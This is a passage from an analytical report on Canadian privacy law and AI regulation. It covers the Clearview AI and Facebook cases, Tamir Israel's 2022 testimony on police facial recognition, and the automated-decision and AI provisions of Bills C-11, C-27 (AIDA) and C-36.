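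Neither court was interpreting PIPEDA, the statute Israel relied on. For the Alberta case, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) lists an appeal hearing for 9 October 2026 and no decision. Clearview asked the Supreme Court in April 2026 to hear the British Columbia case, and the request was still pending in early June (Supreme Court of Canada's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026)). In Quebec, the court has ruled on confidentiality but not on the order itself, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*.

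### What the Facebook case could change

The Supreme Court already has a PIPEDA case about consent before it. In 2013 an outside developer launched a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife", which could collect data about its users and their friends. 272 Canadians installed it, but Facebook estimated that the app may have received data about more than 600,000 (CIPPIC (2026)). In 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal held that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent and to protect the data adequately, according to Wall's *Federal Court of Appeal overturns Federal Court decision*.

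If the Supreme Court reads PIPEDA more favourably to companies in Facebook's appeal, two arguments against Clearview will become weaker. Israel cited the Privacy Commissioner's 2019 findings on the app at issue in that appeal to show that people do not expect a stranger to reuse their profiles. The British Columbia court relied on the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in the Facebook case when it rejected Clearview's claim that companies have a right to data that competes with people's right to privacy. The appeal will not decide whether Clearview acted lawfully, since Facebook at least had terms and settings to which users could agree.

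The case is also about how closely a company must monitor those it gives data to (Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*). The RCMP dispute raised the reverse question of how closely a buyer must check its supplier, but under a different statute.

The CCLA intervened in *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, and Israel announced the intervention on the CCLA's website in December 2025. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket, outside lawyers filed and argued the CCLA's case, and the court did not allow interveners to say which side should win. CIPPIC, Israel's former clinic, intervened separately. The court heard the appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment. It had apparently not ruled by late October, when the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026) still discussed the Commissioner's arguments in the case.

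### The 2022 testimony

On 16 June 2022 Israel, then at CIPPIC, testified to the House of Commons ethics committee, which was studying facial recognition. Bill C-27 had been tabled that morning. Much of his testimony was about what police do with a search result (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2022).

Israel gave the example of an officer who searches mugshots with a grainy security-camera image and gets back 25 possible suspects. Police have long known that photo lineups can lead them to fixate on the wrong person. Israel argued that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement, makes this worse because the officer presumes that the right person is somewhere in the gallery. He said that human review can therefore never fully remove the harm.

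The example supports his point more strongly than he said. If the 25 pictures show different people, at least 24 of them are wrong, and all 25 are wrong if the person isn't in the database. The software also picks people who resemble the image, so the wrong matches are the hardest for an officer to rule out. However, Israel gave no figures for how often officers defer to a system, and his remark that automation bias compounds the problem "exponentially" is rhetoric. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who testified beside him, said that American police had falsely arrested several Black men after facial recognition matches. Such cases show that human review sometimes fails, but they don't show how often it does.

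Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal MP, asked whether Parliament could legislate for human error. Israel replied that the law should require human involvement in the decision, but that this would leave many problems of bias unsolved. He again cited the unequal error rates from his border report and added that even an accurate system would be used disproportionately against Indigenous and Black people, as street checks had been.

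Israel called for a moratorium on facial recognition for public safety and national security, and on new uses at the border. If Parliament would not go that far, he wanted the Criminal Code to limit police use to serious crimes. He then added the words "in the absence of reasonable grounds to believe", which, taken literally, would let police use the technology only when they lacked such grounds. He almost certainly meant the opposite, since his 2020 report objected to identification without grounds.

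Even the corrected version is unclear, because Israel did not say whether the test applies to the person police are trying to identify or to everyone whose mugshot they search. When a camera films a robbery, police have good grounds to believe that the person in the picture committed a crime, so a test applied only to that person is easy to meet and does little to protect everyone else in the database. Police have no such grounds against the thousands of other people in the database, so applying the test to everyone would rule out nearly every search.

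He also proposed a permanent ban on automated live facial recognition by police in public places. This was stricter than the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have allowed live use with a judge's approval in cases such as terrorism or a search for a missing child. Live recognition checks everyone who passes, so a warrant that names one suspect does little to protect the others. But Israel's ban would also have stopped police from using it to search for an abducted child.

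The changes he proposed to privacy law were less drastic. Both PIPEDA and the Privacy Act would classify biometric information as sensitive, and PIPEDA would always require express consent for it. Companies and agencies would have to file an impact assessment with the Privacy Commissioner before adopting an intrusive technology. The Commissioner could then hold a public process and limit the technology or suspend its use. Quebec already had a similar system. Organisations there must notify the regulator before they start using a biometric database, and the regulator can forbid its use.

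Israel's best evidence for stronger powers came from the Clearview case. The company challenged the three provincial orders in court but not the federal finding, and he attributed this to the federal finding not being binding. In Illinois, by contrast, the ACLU sued Clearview under a state biometric privacy law and obtained a settlement that permanently barred it from selling access to its database to most private buyers in the United States.

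### The case for police use under safeguards

The federal commissioner did not share Israel's view that police should stop using facial recognition for now. In his 2021 report, he accepted that it could help solve crimes and find missing people. The draft guidance he published with his provincial and territorial counterparts would let police use it if they had lawful authority and evidence of a specific need, not just general usefulness, and if an officer reviewed each match before anyone was detained, investigated or charged.

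A witness for the Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, also argued for safeguards. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the board's new AI policy treats any tool that uses facial recognition or other biometrics as high-risk. The police must review such a tool before adopting it, then track its effects, including unintended ones, for at least two years.

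The RCMP's reason for using Clearview is probably the most persuasive case for safeguards. Police want to rescue children who appear in abuse images, and other ways of finding them may fail. Israel's Criminal Code limit would allow such searches, but his moratorium would not. But the RCMP could not show that most of its searches were of this kind. That is a good reason to log every search and have an outsider check the logs, but a weaker reason to ban all searches.

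In its October 2022 report, the committee recommended a federal moratorium on the use of facial recognition by police and industry unless they consulted the Privacy Commissioner or obtained a judge's authorisation. It also asked the government to amend section 4 of the Privacy Act so that institutions must ensure their suppliers act lawfully, which would settle the RCMP dispute in the Commissioner's favour. Law360 Canada noted that the report quoted Israel as saying that border agencies adopt the technology without due consideration of its harms. Parliament has not imposed the moratorium, and C-36, the pending privacy bill, concerns companies rather than the police.

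### Police AI policies and algorithmic policing

With no federal rules, police boards and forces have had to write their own. Toronto's board adopted its policy in 2022, and Spacing traced it directly to public anger over police use of Clearview. The police were already using a facial recognition system for mugshots, so the policy could not require a review before that system was adopted. In January 2024 Ontario's privacy commissioner was still writing to the board about how the policy applied to the mugshot database (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy* (2024)).

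Israel did not write the main civil-liberties texts on Toronto police use of facial recognition and AI. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association published *CCLA Deputation Facial Recognition Technology Used Toronto Police Services* in 2019, years before he joined. It called for a moratorium until standards were in place and warned that prosecutions involving the technology were in jeopardy. *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence* (Thomasen, Dunn and colleagues, 2021), from the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund and the Citizen Lab, was the chief academic response to the draft policy. Christopher Parsons, who has written with Israel on IMSI catchers, contributed to it, but Israel did not. None of the ten texts that the CCLA published under Israel's name between June and December 2025 deals with police AI policies.

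Toronto's policy does part of what Israel called for in his testimony. It makes the police justify a tool before they adopt it, but it leaves the decision to the police and their own board. He wanted the legislature or an independent regulator to decide.

He has written even less about predictive policing, in which software uses past data to forecast where crimes will occur or who may be involved in them. The main Canadian study is *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), by Kate Robertson, Cynthia Khoo and Yolanda Song. The Citizen Lab's *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends the study to the board, and Israel cites it in his border report. He also testified that a landlord can't openly refuse an Indigenous tenant, but that an algorithm trained on biased records could produce the same refusal without a reason that anyone could challenge.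 Records of past arrests and street checks could bias a policing tool in the same way.

In his border report, Israel also argued that the Privacy Act's accuracy duty may require an agency to test its software for known racial biases. He drew on *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), in which the Supreme Court considered psychological and risk-assessment tools that the federal prison service used on Indigenous inmates. The service had long known that such tools might be culturally biased, but it never checked whether the ones it used worked for Indigenous people. The court held that this failure breached the service's own legal duty to use accurate information, which is similar to the Privacy Act's. A testing requirement under the Privacy Act would apply to the RCMP but not to municipal forces, which fall under provincial law.

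Police have extended their use of facial recognition. In 2024 the York and Peel regional forces, near Toronto, adopted facial recognition software to search mugshots. The moratorium Israel proposed would have stopped this, but his fallback proposal would have allowed such searches for serious crimes. In December 2025 Edmonton police began testing body-worn cameras with facial recognition. The permanent ban Israel proposed in 2022 would cover those cameras if they alerted officers on the street to a match.

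## Canada's proposed rules for AI and automated decisions

Between 2020 and 2026, the federal government proposed rules for AI and automated decisions, mostly for companies, but Israel took little part in the debate under his own name. He did not sign CIPPIC's 2020 comments to the Privacy Commissioner, and two of his future colleagues wrote the CCLA's 2023 submission on Bill C-27. On the day the government tabled that bill, Israel told the ethics committee about it, saying only that it would enact AIDA and reform PIPEDA, and then listed changes he wanted beyond it. In June 2026, he gave his own assessment of Bill C-36. Most of the positions below are therefore those of CIPPIC, the CCLA or coalitions.

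### The Privacy Commissioner's 2020 consultation

In January 2020 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked experts to comment on eleven proposals for adapting PIPEDA to AI. PIPEDA requires a company to state its purpose when it collects personal information and to collect no more than that purpose requires. The Office's *Consultation on the OPC's Proposals for ensuring appropriate regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) pointed out that machine learning is hard to fit within either rule, because developers want as much data as they can get and may not know what it is useful for until the software has analysed it.

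The Commissioner wanted the law to treat privacy as a human right. People would gain a right to an explanation of automated decisions and a right to object to them, with exceptions. Where meaningful consent was impracticable, a company could rely on another legal ground, but only after considering consent and publishing a privacy impact assessment. The Commissioner also wanted the power to issue binding orders and fines.

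CIPPIC replied jointly with a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado and more than 20 scholars, including Michael Geist. *Comments of Privacy Researchers on Proposals 4 and 5* (Fayer, Reid and colleagues, 2020) addresses only the right to an explanation and the duty to build privacy and human rights into a system's design, so it does not show what CIPPIC thought about new exceptions to consent.

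They treated an explanation as a means of contesting a decision, since nobody can do that without knowing how the company reached it. The company would have to tell the person that a system had made the decision, what kinds of data it used, why the company thought them relevant and roughly how much each factor weighed. It would not have to hand over its source code, but it would have to offer more than a counterfactual, such as telling a rejected borrower that another $5,000 of income would have been enough.

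Fayer and colleagues also noted that individual rights leave enforcement to the people affected, who may never notice the decision and can only react after the harm. They therefore wanted companies to assess any algorithmic system that makes judgements about people before its release, and to keep assessing it afterwards. Affected groups and outside experts would take part, the company would publish at least a summary, and the Commissioner could spot-check the results. They warned that without these safeguards, companies would write self-serving assessments.

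The proposal would have been expensive to comply with. It covered a shop's product recommendations as well as a bank's lending model, and the signatories wanted no exemption for small firms because Clearview AI, a small company, had affected hundreds of millions of people. To make compliance easier, they suggested that industries draft codes of conduct for the regulator to approve.

After receiving 86 submissions, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada issued its final recommendations in November in *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020). The Commissioner kept the right to an explanation, and companies would not be able to refuse one by citing trade secrets. The Commissioner also replaced the right to object, proposed in January, with a right to contest a decision before a human. An objection, like withdrawing consent, ends the processing and with it the application for a loan or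 a job, whereas someone who contests a decision can stay in the process and argue.

Both rights would have applied even if a person was involved in the decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the Commissioner feared that companies would add a token human to avoid such a rule.

The Commissioner recommended much weaker requirements for impact assessments than CIPPIC did. Companies would have to complete an assessment before using data without consent, but the law would only encourage assessments in other cases. The recommendations did not require assessments to be published.

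Alongside new rights, the November document recommended giving companies more freedom to use data without consent. They could do so for internal research, for purposes compatible with the original one, and for "legitimate commercial interests". In return, a company would have to weigh its interest against the person's rights and remove identifying details from any data it used for research.

It is hard to tell how much CIPPIC influenced any of this. The Commissioner had proposed a right to an explanation before CIPPIC wrote its comments. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor then at McGill University, signed those comments and also wrote the report the Commissioner had ordered for the final recommendations (Cofone (2020), in *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*). The Commissioner could only advise, and the government tabled its own bill, C-11, that same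 month.

### Automated decisions in Bills C-11 and C-27

Both bills would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA). They defined an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so a company could not have avoided the rules by having an employee approve each result. According to the Library of Parliament, clauses 62 and 63 of each bill contained the right to an explanation.

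C-11 gave that right to anyone about whom a system had made a "prediction, recommendation or decision", however minor, so Mondaq's *Privacy Law for the Digital Economy* described it as covering all such systems. C-27 limited the right to results "that could have a significant impact" on the person, but it was more specific about what the company had to tell them.

| | PIPEDA | C-11 (2020) | C-27 (2022) |
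|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an explanation | No explicit right | Any prediction, recommendation or decision, on request | Only one that could have a significant impact, on request |
| What it must contain | – | The result explained, and how the company obtained the data | Type and source of the data, and the "reasons or principal factors" |
| Notice to the person that a system was used | No specific duty | Only a general public account | Only a general public account |
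| Right to object or have a human decide | No | No | No |

Suppose an online lender scores applicants out of 1,000 and automatically refuses anyone below 600. One applicant scores 570, partly because her file wrongly includes a payment missed by someone else with the same name.

Under PIPEDA, she can ask to see the information the lender holds about her and have errors corrected. She has no explicit right to know how her data led to the refusal, so she may not realise that the missed payment mattered. She can withdraw her consent, but she won't get the loan if she does.

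Under C-11, the lender would have had to explain the refusal if she asked, and to tell her how it obtained her data. That might have led her to the credit bureau where the error began. But the bill did not define what counted as an explanation, so the lender might have tried to comply by telling her only that her score was below 600.

Under C-27, she would first have had to show that the refusal could have a significant impact on her, which should have been easy. The GDPR has a similar threshold, and its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, as Sookman (2022) noted in *CPPA problems and criticisms*. The lender would then have had to name the principal factors behind the refusal. If the missed payment was one of them, she could have found the mistake and had it corrected.

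C-27 was the better bill for this applicant, but it was worse for people with smaller losses, such as a borrower offered a slightly higher interest rate, because the company would have been the first to judge whether the impact was significant. Many small losses could also add up to a pattern of discrimination, which no single customer would have been entitled to have explained.

Neither bill would have required the lender to reconsider. Even if the applicant had proved that the missed payment was someone else's, they would have had no right to a new score or to speak with a person. An MP on the committee studying C-27 contrasted this with Quebec's law, which provides for a review, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Quebec's rule is otherwise narrower, because it covers only decisions that a system makes without human involvement. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's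 *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* also called for rights to object and to appeal.

A more basic problem was that people rarely request an explanation of an automated decision they don't know about. A committee witness gave the example of refused credit card applicants, who get no explanation and so can't tell that a machine may have decided. The witness wanted companies to be required to tell people about such decisions (openparliament.ca). CIPPIC's co-signatories had asked for the same notice in 2020.

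In its submission on the CPPA, the CCLA (2023) mainly asked Parliament to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right, protect sensitive information better and fix the rules on consent. Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* singled out two of its 23 recommendations. One concerned biometrics, which Israel had also wanted the law to treat as sensitive. The other opposed letting businesses bypass consent by citing their legitimate interests. The Commissioner's 2020 advice, by contrast, had accepted such an exception if it came with strong safeguards.

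C-11 never got past second reading in the House of Commons. It expired when the government called an election in the summer of 2021, as The Logic reported in *Ottawa takes second shot at overhauling Canada's consumer privacy laws*. That November, well before Israel joined, the CCLA published a post calling the bill "the gift that needed returning". C-27 followed in June 2022 and added a third part.

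### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

That third part, AIDA, would have regulated international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, according to the official summary in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022). Companies responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output. The bill would also have prohibited building or using AI with illegally obtained personal information, and making a system available if its use caused serious harm.

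The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to regulations that the government would write later. Parliament would therefore have voted on the duties without knowing which systems they covered. Tim McSorley, national coordinator of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, objected that most of the definitions and rules would come only after the bill passed.

AIDA would have made the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry responsible for enforcement, with the power to order companies to produce records. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have been an official in the minister's department, which also promotes Canada's AI industry. In December 2023, a coalition of 30 groups and individuals told MPs that it did not trust the department to administer the rules wisely and asked them to remove AIDA from C-27 (The Wire Report's *Civil society groups call for AIDA to be considered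 separately from C-27* (2023)).

AIDA did not apply to federal institutions. It also excluded technology controlled by the military and the intelligence agencies, and the government could extend that exclusion by regulation. For facial recognition, the exclusion of federal institutions is the most important gap, because AIDA might have put duties on a company like Clearview as a seller but none on the RCMP as its customer. Federal departments were already subject to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires them to assess a system and test it for bias before using it. But the directive is internal policy, and Fayer and colleagues had criticised it for giving the public no meaningful part in the assessments.

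The bill defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. The CCLA objected that the bill missed the complexity of AI's risks to communities and fundamental rights. For example, a system that shows fewer job advertisements to everyone in a poor neighbourhood may do the area serious harm without causing any one resident a loss they could prove.

AIDA partly covered discrimination under a separate heading, "biased output." According to Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), AIDA defined this as output that directly or indirectly treats a person adversely, without justification, on a prohibited ground such as race. A face-matching system with unequal error rates could have met that definition. Bias by postal code might also have met it if postal code stood in for race, but not if it stood in only for income,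 which is not a prohibited ground.

The government argued that AI was changing too fast for a fixed list in a statute and that Canada needed to act soon. In a letter to the committee in November 2023, the minister wrote that "the cost of delay to Canadians would be significant" and that AI might otherwise stay unregulated "for many more years" (Fasken's *Bill C-27 Federal Government Releases Amendments to Canada's Proposed AI Law* (2023)). These arguments are in tension, because the more the bill left to regulation, the longer companies and the public would have waited after its passage for rules they could apply.

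The amendments enclosed with that letter partly addressed the critics' concerns. They listed seven classes of high-impact system in the bill itself, including systems used in hiring, health care and policing. Another class covered the use of biometric information to identify people, except where someone consents to a check of their own identity. That exception roughly matches the distinction between one-to-many and one-to-one comparison, so a search of mugshots would have been high-impact, but using face recognition to unlock one's own phone would not. The amendments also strengthened the AI and Data Commissioner's role, but the bill still excluded government.

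The process made the critics angrier. In September 2023, before the committee began its study, 45 organisations and experts complained that "shoehorning" AI rules into a privacy bill would leave too little time for them (CCLA's *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach*). On the first day of the study, the government promised a major rewrite, so groups that had prepared submissions on the old text, such as the CCLA, were commenting on a bill that was about to change. However, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) had given the committee an outline on 3 October, and its members had agreed to wait for the full wording until their hearings on AIDA.

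On 25 April 2024 the CCLA joined about 60 organisations, companies and experts in calling on the government to withdraw AIDA. The CCLA called the bill "a disaster for privacy and human rights" and its handling a disaster for democracy. According to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, the signatories wanted a broad public consultation and then a revised bill. McSorley wrote that such a bad law would be "worse than no bill at all".

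Whether he was right depends on how easily Parliament could have improved AIDA later. Even a weak statute would have created duties and an office to enforce them, and Parliament could have amended it. But passing it might also have let the government treat the matter as settled while the police and intelligence agencies remained outside the law. The government, which had written AIDA, was the clearest advocate of passing it promptly. Brandusescu and Sieber, two McGill researchers, told the committee that an act was "desperately needed", but they wanted one that shared AI's benefits more widely.

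C-27 was still in committee when the session ended in January 2025, so the House never held a final vote on it. AIDA died along with the privacy reforms that its critics had wanted to separate from it. The minister has turned out to be right about timing, since Canada still has no general AI statute nearly two years later. But "unregulated" was an exaggeration, because privacy and human rights law applied to AI throughout.

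### Federal AI policy since 2025

The next government did not bring AIDA back. In May 2025 the CCLA and 13 other organisations called for an overhaul of Ottawa's approach to digital policy. The government consulted on a new AI strategy that autumn. In *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy* (2025), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada urged the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, to pursue a strategy that respected fundamental rights. In January 2026 civil society groups started their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, which the CCLA promoted.

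The strategy, *AI for All*, appeared in June 2026. It rejected a standalone AI law in favour of targeted legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Two bills followed that month. One of them, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would impose safety duties on social media platforms and chatbot services. The day after its introduction, the CCLA warned that the bill threatened privacy and freedom of expression.

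The other was C-36, the privacy bill. It is not a new version of AIDA, but its clause 63 provides for human review of automated decisions as well as an explanation, according to Gowling WLG. Neither earlier bill gave the refused borrower human review.

In the CCLA's *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, Israel said that the bill offered "scant constraints on AI" and made commercial interests and trade obligations core considerations in applying the law. He also objected that companies could ignore consent and keep data indefinitely once they had "superficially" de-identified it. In the accompanying text, the CCLA credited the bill with better enforcement and a transparency measure for algorithmic decisions, but argued that broad exceptions weakened them.

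His complaint about AI is fair if he means duties on the systems themselves. AIDA would have made companies reduce the risks of a high-impact system before anyone complained, whereas a right to an explanation or a review helps only after a decision. The complaint is less fair to the review provision, which goes further for individuals than C-27 did. His point about de-identified data depends on how thoroughly companies must remove identifying details. The Commissioner also recommended looser rules for this data in 2020, but only for internal research, with an impact assessment first and a ban on re-identifying anyone.

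The CCLA also criticized C-36 for having no transparency or oversight measures for police use of data held by private companies, an issue that connects the bill to Israel's work on policing.

Rules for government itself may come through the Privacy Act. Ottawa has proposed making privacy impact assessments a legal requirement for federal institutions, which is close to what Tamir Israel requested in 2022. In the May white paper *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, Cofone (2026) supported the change because the current requirement is only an unenforceable policy. Departments carry out assessments inconsistently, and the Commissioner cannot make them fix even obvious deficiencies.

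Cofone's main reservation was about when an assessment would be required. An institution would need one when a programme uses personal data "to make a decision about someone", a test he thought suited to paper-based government. Much of what worries Israel happens before any such decision. If the RCMP searched a database of faces, it could argue that the software had only produced leads and that officers would make the decisions later.
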